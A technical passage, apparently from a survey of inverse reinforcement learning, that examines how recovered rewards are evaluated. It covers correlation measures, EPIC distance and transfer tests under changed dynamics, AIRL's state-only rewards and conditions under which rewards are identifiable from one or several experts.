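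*IQ-Learn* specifies only in its appendix that the 0.99 is a correlation of returns, the total rewards of whole episodes, in an experiment with 10 expert demonstrations. As the calculation above shows, a correlation this high is compatible with very poor agreement on single steps.

It is also unclear from the appendix whether the ten demonstrations were used only to train the algorithm or were also the episodes compared. This matters because the returns of Hopper's expert episodes hardly vary (Garg and colleagues report 3,533 ± 39). If the demonstrations were the episodes compared, a correlation of 0.99 within such a narrow range would be a good result, though based on only ten points. If the episodes came from policies of very different skill, the recovered reward would only have to separate good runs from bad ones.

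The reported correlations for four other tasks are 0.99 for CartPole, 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole, and the true reward is 1 at every step until the pole falls. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the 0.99 must also describe whole episodes, where the true return is just the number of steps. Any recovered reward with a steady positive average would have a correlation close to 1.

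On Hopper, Garg and colleagues made the same comparison for two other methods. SQIL, which gives a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's own, had a correlation of 0.72. GAIL had 0.90, although its discriminator's output approaches a constant as imitation improves. When Sapora and colleagues retrained policies on the final reward of a GAIL-based method, the policies stalled on Hopper. The implementations differ, but I wouldn't take an episode correlation of 0.90 as a sign that a reward can train a new policy.

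Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, so the rewards can't simply be reused in another environment. The 0.99 figure is consistent with this, since the comparison used the training dynamics.

### How the choice of states decides the score

All of these measures average over the compared pairs or runs, so a recovered reward's score depends on the sample. In the two-room example, an optimal expert who starts in A walks once and then stays in B. On those two pairs the true rewards are 0 and 2, and the reward that undervalues B gives 0 and 1. Its correlation with the true reward is then 1, since two points always lie on a line. The mistake only matters in comparison with staying in A, which the expert never does.

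The spread of the sample matters too. If the errors are unrelated to the true reward and have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_r^2}},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the true reward over the sample. Errors of size 1 give a correlation of 0.995 if the true rewards have a spread of 10, and 0.71 if they have a spread of 1. Evaluators can therefore raise the correlation just by adding some disastrous behaviour to the comparison. It also means that correlations from papers with different samples are not comparable, even on the same task.

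Two rewards can agree well on average but disagree in the region a new policy will move toward. Beigi and colleagues worried about this for the language-model rewards they recovered, because tuning a model on a reward pushes it toward the highest-scoring responses. Alongside the correlations, they report how much the top tenth of responses under the recovered reward overlaps with the top tenth under the true one. Averaged over their true reward models, the Pearson correlation was 0.885, the rank correlation was 0.865 and the overlap was 91.1%, compared with about 10% for two unrelated rewards. Among the sampled responses, the recovered rewards were therefore no less reliable at the top of the range than overall, but a policy trained hard enough may produce responses unlike any in the sample.

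### Separate scores for visited and unvisited states

Tran and colleagues report separate correlations for on-support and off-support states. They study many agents who act in the same environment with different rewards, and call each agent's reward a task. For a given task, a state is on-support if the task's agent visited it, and off-support if only other agents did. Tran and colleagues make no claim about states that no agent visited.

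The LowRank method exploits the overlap between agents by assuming that every agent's action preferences are a weighted mixture of a few shared patterns (four in the main experiments). A classifier fits the patterns and the weights to all the demonstrations together. The method then converts each pattern into a reward and combines these rewards using each agent's weights. If two agents have similar weights, one's behaviour is evidence about what the other would do in a room it never entered.

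Before correlating anything, Tran and colleagues normalise the true reward. As described earlier, their method picks the one compatible reward that averages to a known number in each state, here zero with equal weights on all actions. Comparing that with the raw true reward would count the difference in shaping as an error. The member of the true reward's compatible set that meets the condition is

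$$r_{\text{norm}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^u(s')] - V^u(s),$$

where $V^u$ is the true value of choosing every action uniformly at random. In words, it is the advantage of an action over a random one, if all later choices are random as well. For the earlier example with buttons L and R this gives 0.5 and −0.5, as in the table there.

Subtracting each state's average reward instead would be a mistake. In the button example, this would give zero everywhere, because the true rewards never differ between actions in the same state. Tran and colleagues say only that they normalise the true rewards to match their condition, but their theory supports the version with shaping. Once the shaping is settled this way, differences in scale don't matter because they don't affect Pearson correlation.

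They ran three simulated domains:

- *Highway*, a driving task in which agents differ in how they weigh speed, collisions, distance to the car ahead and lane changes.
- *FourRooms*, a 19 by 19 grid where agents collect coloured objects, prefer different colours, and see only the cells around them.
- *RecSim*, in which simulated users click on one of ten recommended items or skip. A topic loses all its appeal after 5 to 8 clicks, depending on the topic.

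The main baseline is GenPQR, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). It estimates one agent's policy with a classifier, then uses regression to convert that policy into a normalised reward. LowRank extends this procedure to many tasks. Tran and colleagues also ran IQ-Learn on each task separately, and a method that sorts the tasks into four clusters. The table shows the off-support correlations with 128 tasks.

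| Decisions observed per task | Method | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | LowRank | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 500 | GenPQR, each task alone | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 500 | IQ-Learn, each task alone | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 500 | Four clusters | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | LowRank | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 100 | GenPQR, each task alone | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 100 | IQ-Learn, each task alone | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
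| 100 | Four clusters | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

LowRank does best in nearly every setting, though clustering matches it on Highway with 500 decisions. Its correlation of 0.53 on FourRooms is still modest, since it accounts for only 28% of the variance in the true reward. With 100 decisions on Highway, the methods that treat each task separately have slightly negative correlations, so in the places their agent didn't go, their rewards tend, if anything, to be higher where the true reward is lower.

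IQ-Learn's correlations here range from −0.07 to 0.65, far below 0.99. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks and amounts of data, and one correlated rewards over whole episodes while the other correlated rewards in states the agent had never visited.

More data from the same agent helps only if it includes new states. When Tran and colleagues raised the number of decisions per task from 100 to 10,000, the single-task methods nearly caught up on Highway, where a long enough drive covers most situations. The gap remained in the other two domains.

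They also tested whether coverage is the cause. At selected states, they deleted more and more observations from the agents that carried the most information about one shared pattern. At control states, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting that pattern. The error along the targeted pattern grew steadily with the deletions, and the excess error over the controls was concentrated in that pattern. The error therefore depends on which agents visited a state as well as on the number of observations.

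### What off-support errors cost in a changed environment

A low off-support correlation doesn't harm an agent that stays on-support. To see what happens when the agent leaves the support, Tran and colleagues changed RecSim so that it recommended each user's favourite topic less often, which pushes the user towards topics it had rarely clicked. They computed the best policy for each recovered reward in the changed environment and expressed that policy's true return as a share of the best attainable.

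With no change, IQ-Learn and plain imitation were competitive with LowRank. As the change grew, LowRank did best. The IQ-Learn policies' return fell by 17.1 percentage points for every additional 10% of time the new policy spent in off-support states, and GenPQR's fell by 17.6 points. LowRank's return showed no clear trend (a rise of 2.6 points, 95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

LowRank also had by far the highest off-support correlation in RecSim, so the direct measure identified the method that transferred best. It didn't predict the small difference between the other two, since GenPQR had a higher correlation than IQ-Learn but its return fell slightly faster. Tran and colleagues ran this test only in RecSim. In Highway and FourRooms, ordinary runs already exposed the features that determine the reward, and plausible changes to the dynamics didn't push agents off-support as cleanly.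 RecSim also has few enough states for exact planning, so training errors can't affect the result. All the agents are simulated, and the paper leaves a test on real behaviour to future work.

### Removing the shaping with EPIC

The normalisation in that study depends on the source dynamics, through the value of random behaviour. Gleave and colleagues remove shaping without using the dynamics at all. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first replaces each reward $R$ by

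$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers $R(s,a,s')$ by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by 1, which the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. The same happens at $s'$. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) writes out what is left of the shaping, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$. This is the same for every transition, so Pearson correlation absorbs it. EPIC then correlates the two converted rewards over a comparison distribution and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

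The comparison distribution has to include the transitions that optimal policies for either reward make. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of planning with one reward instead of the other is at most proportional to the EPIC distance times a factor $K$. This factor bounds how many times more often these policies make any transition than the comparison distribution contains it. If the distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite $K$ exists and the theorem gives no bound on regret. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, for example by mixing random actions with expert behaviour. Their maze experiment, described in a later section, shows how a narrow distribution can go wrong.

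A more direct way to deal with shaping is to search all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version nearest to the other reward. Gleave and colleagues also tried this. On the task with the agent on a line, the search took 31 hours, compared with less than two for EPIC, and still gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC to compare rewards from successive rounds of design with a benchmark's reference reward, on a narrow distribution of 1,024 transitions from an already competent policy. The distance had almost no relation to how well policies trained on the rewards performed. Its rank correlation with benchmark score was −0.08 on ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated robots, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. A likely reason is that a new policy has to learn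 from the reward in many states that a competent policy never enters. Another is that the training runs were stopped early based on the benchmark score, which can make a poor reward look better than it is.

### Comparing recovered rewards with each other

With human demonstrators there is no true reward to correlate with, but researchers can still correlate the rewards recovered by different algorithms or runs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) does this for 52 people in a pedestrian task and 47 in a highway task. For each person, it compares the rewards from a new version of adversarial IRL with those from the standard version, over all actions at the states in that person's training data. Runs of the same method with different random seeds had correlations between about 0.80 and 0.88, and correlations between the two methods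 were about as high.

The same study checks whether the reward is just the policy in another form, as the expert's log-probabilities would be. It correlates the difference in reward between moving up and doing nothing with each person's log-odds of moving up. The median rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.61, so the reward reflects what people tended to do but is not a copy of it.

Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different techniques or data, because they think a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. That argument is stronger if the techniques make different mistakes. Two versions of adversarial IRL, for example, share a model of the expert, so both can recover the same wrong reward if people don't behave as the model predicts.

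## Testing the recovered reward under changed dynamics

A recovered reward is supposed to be more useful than a copied policy when actions start to have different consequences. A transfer test checks this in four steps:

1. Run IRL on demonstrations from a *source environment*.
2. Freeze the recovered reward.
3. Train a new policy on it from scratch in a *target environment*.
4. Measure that policy's return in the target under the true reward.

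With $P'$ for the target's dynamics, the *transfer regret* is

$$V_{r,P'}^{\pi^*_{r,P'}} - V_{r,P'}^{\pi^*_{\hat r,P'}}.$$

This is the EVD computed in the target. If the evaluator trains the policies instead of solving for them exactly, some of the measured loss again comes from the optimiser.

Papers use "transfer" for several kinds of change, which probe different properties of the reward.

| Change | Example | What the test probes |
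|---|---|---|
| New layout, same features | Objects move to other cells, as in the Objectworld tests of 2011 and 2015 | Whether the reward depends on the right features |
| New dynamics | A wall moves, so the old route is blocked | Whether the reward favours the goal or only the old route |
| New body | Two of a robot's legs stop working | Whether the reward favours the result or only the old way of moving |
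| New start states | The agent starts where no demonstration went | Whether the reward is right at off-support states |

A single experiment often combines several of these changes. Moving a wall, for instance, changes the dynamics but also sends the agent through parts of the maze that the expert never visited, so either could cause a failure.

### Baselines in the target

A return in the target is hard to interpret without three baselines:

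- *The copied source policy*, which runs unchanged in the target. If it does as well as the retrained policy, the change was too mild to show any advantage of having a reward.
- *The true reward re-optimised in the target*, with the same training algorithm and the same number of steps. This shows how much return was attainable.
- *A random policy*, which shows how much return an agent gets without learning anything.

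The evaluator can then put the result on a common scale:

$$\frac{V_{\text{recovered reward}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{true reward}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the recovered reward worked as well as the true one, and 0 means it was no better than acting at random. Retraining a policy on the frozen reward in the source environment also helps. If that fails too, the change of environment may not be the cause.

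### Why an advantage function fails after a change

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state environment. In state S the agent can press button a, which leads to A, or button b, which leads to B. From A or B it can only return to S. Leaving A gives a reward of 1, leaving B gives −1, and pressing a button gives 0. There is no discounting.

An equally good explanation of the expert's behaviour is a reward of 1 for pressing a, −1 for pressing b, and 0 for returning. This is the true reward shaped by a potential of 1 at A and −1 at B. In the source, both rewards lead a planner to press a every time. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. Over a run of 100 steps from S, the true returns are:

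| Agent in the target | Button | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the true reward | b | 50 |
| Planner with the shaped reward | a | −50 |
| Copied source policy | a | −50 |
| Random policy | Either | 0 on average |

The shaped reward has an EVD of zero in the source and a transfer regret of 100 in the target. It does no better than the copied policy because it only encodes which button the expert pressed. A recovered *advantage function*, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which at temperature 1 equals the expert's log-probabilities, has the same defect. It includes the value of the state that the action leads to in the source, which no longer applies when the action leads to a different state.

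Normalising the reward doesn't necessarily help. In this example, the earlier condition that rewards average zero in every state selects the shaped reward. Hao and colleagues likewise define the target reward only after fixing a normalisation. They then divide the error in the target into reward error from the source demonstrations and planning error from limited data on the target's transitions. The usual method estimates the reward first and treats it as exact when planning. Theirs solves both problems together, so the target informs the reward estimate. This can reduce estimation error, but if the true reward doesn't satisfy the chosen normalisation, the method may produce a very accurate estimate of the wrong reward in the compatible set.

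### Disentangled rewards and the AIRL discriminator

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward $\hat r$ *disentangled* with respect to the true reward $r$ and a set of dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ if both rewards have the same optimal policy under all of them:

$$\pi^*_{\hat r,T}(a \mid s) = \pi^*_{r,T}(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}.$$

The optimal policy here is the entropy-regularised one. A reward is disentangled only with respect to a particular set of dynamics, so it can be disentangled for small changes in the dynamics but not for large ones.

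Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to learn such a reward by giving the shaping a place of its own. The discriminator has the form described earlier, but $f$ now also depends on the next state and has two parts, each with its own parameters:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to tell expert steps from the learner's and improving the learner's policy on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi$. Afterwards, the researcher keeps $g$ as the recovered reward and discards $h$.

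This works because $f$ has to match the expert's advantage when imitation is perfect. Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and that the true reward depends only on the state. Then

$$g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,V(s') - V(s)$$

for every possible step from $s$ to $s'$. Writing $u = h - V$, this becomes

$$g(s) - r(s) = u(s) - \gamma\,u(s').$$

The left side doesn't depend on the next state, so $u$ must have the same value at every state reachable from $s$ in one step. If such equalities connect all the states, $u$ is a constant $c$, so $g$ equals the true reward plus $(1-\gamma)c$, and $h$ equals the expert's value function plus $c$.

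The *decomposability condition* requires the equalities to link every state to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds, for example, if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

### The two theorems on state-only rewards

In their first theorem, Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition. They prove that if IRL then finds a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy, this reward is disentangled for all dynamics. The proof shows that the recovered reward equals the true one up to a constant.

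The three-state environment doesn't satisfy the condition, because no state leads to both S and A, so even a state-only search may not recover the true reward. Rewards of 3 at S, −2 at A and −4 at B explain the expert as well as the true 0, 1 and −1, because each round trip has the same total under both. This reward still works when the wires are swapped, since a planner still prefers A to B. But in a target where the agent can also stay put, a planner with this reward stays in S for all 100 steps, with a true return of 0. The best policy goes to A and stays there, for a return of 99. If the expert had been able to stay put in the source, its behaviour would have ruled this reward out.

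According to the second theorem, the converse also holds, so a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is true for rewards of the form $\hat r(s,a)$. In an environment where two actions from a state lead to the same next state, a state-only true reward makes the actions equally good, so a disentangled reward must give both the same reward.

But the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and there it conflicts with the shaping theorem of 1999. The reward $r(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ has the same optimal policy as $r(s)$ under all dynamics, although it isn't state-only. The conflict doesn't show up in the proof because the two-button counterexample ties the shaping to the button rather than to the state it leads to. A reward that depends on the next state still has a practical weakness. In the source, button a never led to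 B, so a neural network would have to extrapolate the reward for that step.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. Every action earned a reward of 1 in one particular state and 0 in all other states. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function. They then drew new random dynamics and tested a policy optimized for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, but the policy for the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing at random.

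Two larger tests have since become standard. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and a wall forces it to go round one side during training and the other during the test. In the second, the four-legged robot Ant learns to run forwards, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses the same tasks, explains that the disabled ant needs a new gait because it has to turn before it can move forward, whereas the intact ant can move sideways.

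The baselines include a copied policy from GAIL and GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories instead of single steps. Fu and colleagues report these average returns over five runs:

| What the agent uses in the target | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
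| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Copied GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, re-optimised | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Only the state-only version of AIRL learns a reward that transfers to the changed dynamics. In the maze, agents trained on the state-action rewards take the old route, which is now blocked, and so does the copied policy. In the ant task, the state-only reward produces a new gait in which the robot turns to face forwards and crawls on its hind legs.

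There is no random baseline for the targets, but the copied policy can serve as the lower reference point. Measured from there, the state-only reward closes 98% of the gap to the true reward in the maze and 51% on the ant. Fu and colleagues call the resulting behaviour optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze much better than the ant. Some of the shortfall on the ant could come from training rather than the reward.

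GAN-GCL is a weak comparison because it also did badly on the intact ant, with a return of 461 against the expert's 1,538, so its failure in the target environment may have little to do with the changed body. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is more informative, because the state-action version imitates the expert well in the source environment but still fails to transfer. AIRL may also have benefited from its linear reward term, which suits a simple aim such as running forwards, and from continuing to train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, which reduces forgetting.

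*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reran state-only AIRL, and its results support the main result. AIRL scored −8.87 in the maze and 111.7 on the disabled ant. A version that learns a weight for each state scored about the same in the maze but 298.1 on the ant, so a recovered reward can do much better there than AIRL's did.

### True rewards that depend on actions

The theory assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, but in many tasks it also penalizes actions for using fuel or effort. Suppose a robot can get onto a ledge only by jumping, which uses a lot of energy, and the expert never jumps. A state-only reward can fit this behavior only by giving the ledge a low reward. If the target environment has a ramp to the ledge, the retrained robot will still avoid the ledge, even if there is something useful on it.

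Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance in the source environment. On HalfCheetah, whose true reward penalises effort, Fu and colleagues' state-only version had a return of 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the expert. On the simulated swimmer, the two versions were almost equal. The effort penalty may not explain the whole difference on HalfCheetah. A reward that depends on actions can represent such a penalty, but it can also contain shaping again.

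### What the decomposability condition leaves out

The proof of the first theorem has a gap if the dynamics involve chance. It shows that the recovered reward differs from the true one by

$$b(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s') \mid s,a] - f(s)$$

for some function $f$ of the state, and that this must hold for every action $a$. The average of $f$ over next states therefore has to be the same for all actions. The proof goes further and concludes that $f$ is equal at every possible next state, which follows only if each action has a single outcome.

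Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are three states and every action leads to each of them with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, so the decomposability condition holds. But the agent's choices have no effect on which state comes next, so its behaviour is compatible with any state reward.

A condition that does work compares the actions in each state. The reward is determined up to a constant if only constant functions $f$ satisfy

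$$\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big)\,f(s') = 0$$

for all states $s$ and all pairs of actions $a$ and $b$. With 16 states and 4 actions there are 48 independent comparisons for 16 unknown values. Random dynamics will almost always satisfy this, which explains why Fu and colleagues' first experiment worked even though their proof doesn't cover it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different replacement. They average the dynamics over the expert's choices to get one matrix $\mathbf{P}$, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Their condition for recovering a transferable reward is

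$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. They support it with an example where the middle one of three states leads to all three with equal probability, and the agent can never leave the other two. All the states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

This correctly identifies a weakness in the decomposability condition, but the new condition has a similar one. In the environment where all moves are random, every entry of $\mathbf{P}$ is 1/3 and the rank of $\mathbf{P} - I$ is 2, so the condition holds even though the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. The only information comes from comparing actions, and averaging over the expert's choices removes that comparison. The rank condition guarantees that $b$ determines $f$ up to a constant as the discount factor approaches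 1, but it doesn't guarantee that $b$ is constant.

### The random-matrix analysis

Nobody can check the rank condition directly if the dynamics are unknown. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) ask how often a random environment would satisfy it. They draw each row of $\mathbf{P}$ from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the probability among the next states equally likely. One singular value of $\mathbf{P} - I$ is exactly zero, and as the number of states grows, the others lie close to 1 with high probability. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and values far from zero mean that small errors won't change it. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this result.

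The paper concludes from this that poor transfer isn't inherent in AIRL and comes from the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it. The mathematics doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it shows only that the rank condition usually holds under this model, and the condition doesn't guarantee that the reward can be recovered.

Unlike most environments, the model lets an agent jump from any state to any other, while an agent in a maze can only move to a neighbouring cell. For a random walk on a ring of 100 cells, the smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.002, far below 1. The analysis allows for some obstacles by setting the probability of certain moves to zero, but in simulations of a maze, the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider.

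### The choice of training algorithm

The experiments in these two papers are stronger evidence that the training algorithm matters. Several earlier studies had reported poor transfer with AIRL, often using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared SAC with PPO at both stages and tested all four combinations on five pairs of environments: Fu and colleagues' maze and disabled ant, two pairs with more complicated mazes, and an ant with legs twice as long. They included all three baselines and used SAC to re-optimise the true reward.

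Learning the reward with PPO and then retraining with SAC did best overall and came close to the true reward in all five target environments. SAC imitated the expert better than PPO in the source environment, but the rewards learned with it transferred badly whichever algorithm was used for retraining. This is another case in which good imitation in the source environment did not predict a good reward.

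Using PPO at both stages gave good transfer in the original maze but worse transfer than the PPO–SAC combination elsewhere. Both combinations use rewards learned in the same way, so the gap between them is part of the regret due to the optimiser. Someone who had retrained only with PPO could easily have blamed the reward. Measuring how much of the loss comes from PPO itself would also require a control that trains on the true reward with PPO.

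The result also held for rewards saved at six points late in training, so it did not depend on a lucky choice of when to stop. It could still depend on a lucky training run, because rewards saved close together in one run are likely to be similar.

The reason SAC recovers worse rewards is less clear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive an extra term, $\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a' \mid s')]$, that SAC adds to the recovered reward, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. This term depends on the source policy, and therefore on the source dynamics. But the derivation assumes that the expert maximises return alone while the learner also values entropy. The term disappears if both value entropy in the same way, so it comes from modelling the expert incorrectly.

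The random-matrix paper gives a different explanation, that correcting old data with importance weights (ratios between the new and old policies' action probabilities) makes training noisy. Standard SAC doesn't use these weights, so this can't be the direct cause either. The experiments show that the choice of algorithm matters in these tasks, but the reason is still unknown.

### Transfer experiments of 2025 and 2026

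Recent work tries to make the reward depend only on what the source and target have in common. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) observes that running forwards depends on how the ant's torso moves, whichever legs work. The method, TraIRL, needs demonstrations from at least two source environments. One neural network compresses the states from all of them into a few shared variables, and a separate network for each source reconstructs that source's trajectories from those variables. The reward depends only on the shared variables.

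The paper reports these true returns for ants with two different pairs of legs disabled:

| Method | Legs 0 and 2 disabled | Legs 1 and 3 disabled |
|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 3,157 | 2,918 |
| I2L | 2,618 | 2,585 |
| AIRL-ME | 2,190 | 2,098 |
| RIME | 2,188 | 2,191 |
| f-IRL | 1,653 | 1,598 |
| Expert | 3,591 | 3,369 |

TraIRL gets 88% of the expert's return in the first target and 87% in the second. AIRL-ME and RIME swap ranks between the two targets, but the gaps between them are too small to mean much. Even f-IRL, the weakest method, gets almost half the expert's return, and without the returns of a copied policy and a random policy, it is hard to tell how much of any score reflects transfer. These returns aren't comparable with those of Fu and colleagues, whose true reward produced a return of only 316 on their disabled ant.

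*ConTraIRL* (2026) changes the dynamics and the goal together and tests combinations that don't occur among the sources. A new goal changes the true reward, so the method needs some information about the target. It receives 20% of the states from one expert trajectory there, each labelled with the phase of the task, and trains on the sources and targets jointly. The paper then optimises a policy on the learned reward and reports the policy's true return. This test is easier than the four-step protocol, which freezes the reward before the algorithm learns anything about the target. A good score shows that the method can adapt a reward with a little target data, but not that a reward learned from the source alone would transfer.

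*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2026, addresses step 3. It traces many failures to the small policy updates of adversarial methods, which leave the discriminator's reward useful only near the current policy. The new method also searches only near the current policy, but it then makes a smaller change to the reward, chosen so that the resulting policy is optimal everywhere for the new reward. A new policy should then be able to learn from scratch using the final reward. This is necessary for transfer but not sufficient, because a shaped reward can be easy to optimise in the source and still favour the wrong button in the target.

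### How far one successful target generalises

Success in one target shows only that the recovered reward has a good optimal policy under those dynamics. In the three-state example, the reward of 3, −2 and −4 passes the test with swapped wires perfectly but fails when the agent can stay put. An evaluator who tried only the swapped wires would have missed this failure.

Published results on the ant vary in the same way. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that could relearn a policy for one altered ant but not another. The paper suggests that Fu and colleagues' particular changes to the legs may have made relearning easier.

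In *oIRL* (2020), an AIRL policy scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, compared with 335.4 for training on the true reward. On an ant with all its legs doubled in length, it scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for the true reward. These are copied policies, so the experiment doesn't directly test the rewards, although the paper presents it as a test of reward transfer. The results do show that the difficulty of a target depends heavily on which part of the body changes, and that a copied policy can still score fairly well when the change is mild.

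There are theoretical reasons to expect transfer to be limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a condition under which demonstrations from one expert are enough for the reward to transfer, but only when the dynamics change slightly. A more informative experiment would therefore use many target environments whose dynamics differ from the source by varying amounts, and report the worst result as well as the average. Villin and colleagues, for example, use sets of 100 random mazes that range from almost empty to unsolvable.

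## How many environments must be observed before a reward transfers

When demonstrations come from a single environment, whether the recovered reward transfers is partly luck, because only some of the rewards compatible with those demonstrations work in the target environment. Demonstrations of the same task under other dynamics can help, because the reward must then be compatible with the behavior of all the experts.

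### Two environments and the rewards that fit both

Suppose two entropy-regularised experts pursue the same true reward under different dynamics $P_1$ and $P_2$, with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. As shown earlier, a reward fits the first expert if it differs from the true reward by $W_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,W_1(s')$ for some function $W_1$ of the state. It fits the second if the difference has the same form with $W_2$, $\gamma_2$ and $P_2$. To fit both, it must satisfy

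$$W_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,W_1(s') = W_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\,W_2(s')$$

for every state and action. One family of solutions always exists: $W_1 = c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $W_2 = c/(1-\gamma_2)$, which adds the constant $c$ to every reward. If there are no others, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough for transfer to any dynamics.

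Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in 2021, but it was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. With $n$ states, the equations are linear in $2n$ unknowns, the values of $W_1$ and $W_2$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

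$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1,$$

where $P_{i,a}$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$.

An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, with its states renamed, is small enough to check by hand. The agent is either cold or warm and can press button a or b. Each step in the warm state gives a reward of 1, each step in the cold state gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is cold with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, it is cold with probability 0.25, except that pressing a in the cold state raises this to $0.25 + \beta$. With rows for cold-a, cold-b, warm-a and warm-b, the matrix is

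$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.325 & -0.225 & 0.775 - 0.9\beta & -0.675 + 0.9\beta \\ 0.325 & -0.225 & 0.775 & -0.675 \\ -0.675 & 0.775 & -0.225 & 0.325 \\ -0.675 & 0.775 & -0.225 & 0.325 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last two rows are identical, so the rank can be at most 3, which is the required $2n-1$. The first two rows differ only if $\beta > 0$, so the rank is 3 for any positive $\beta$ and 2 if $\beta = 0$. The buttons do nothing in the first environment, so the expert presses them equally often and every reward that depends only on the state fits. In the second environment, the expert avoids button a when cold, which shows a preference for warmth.

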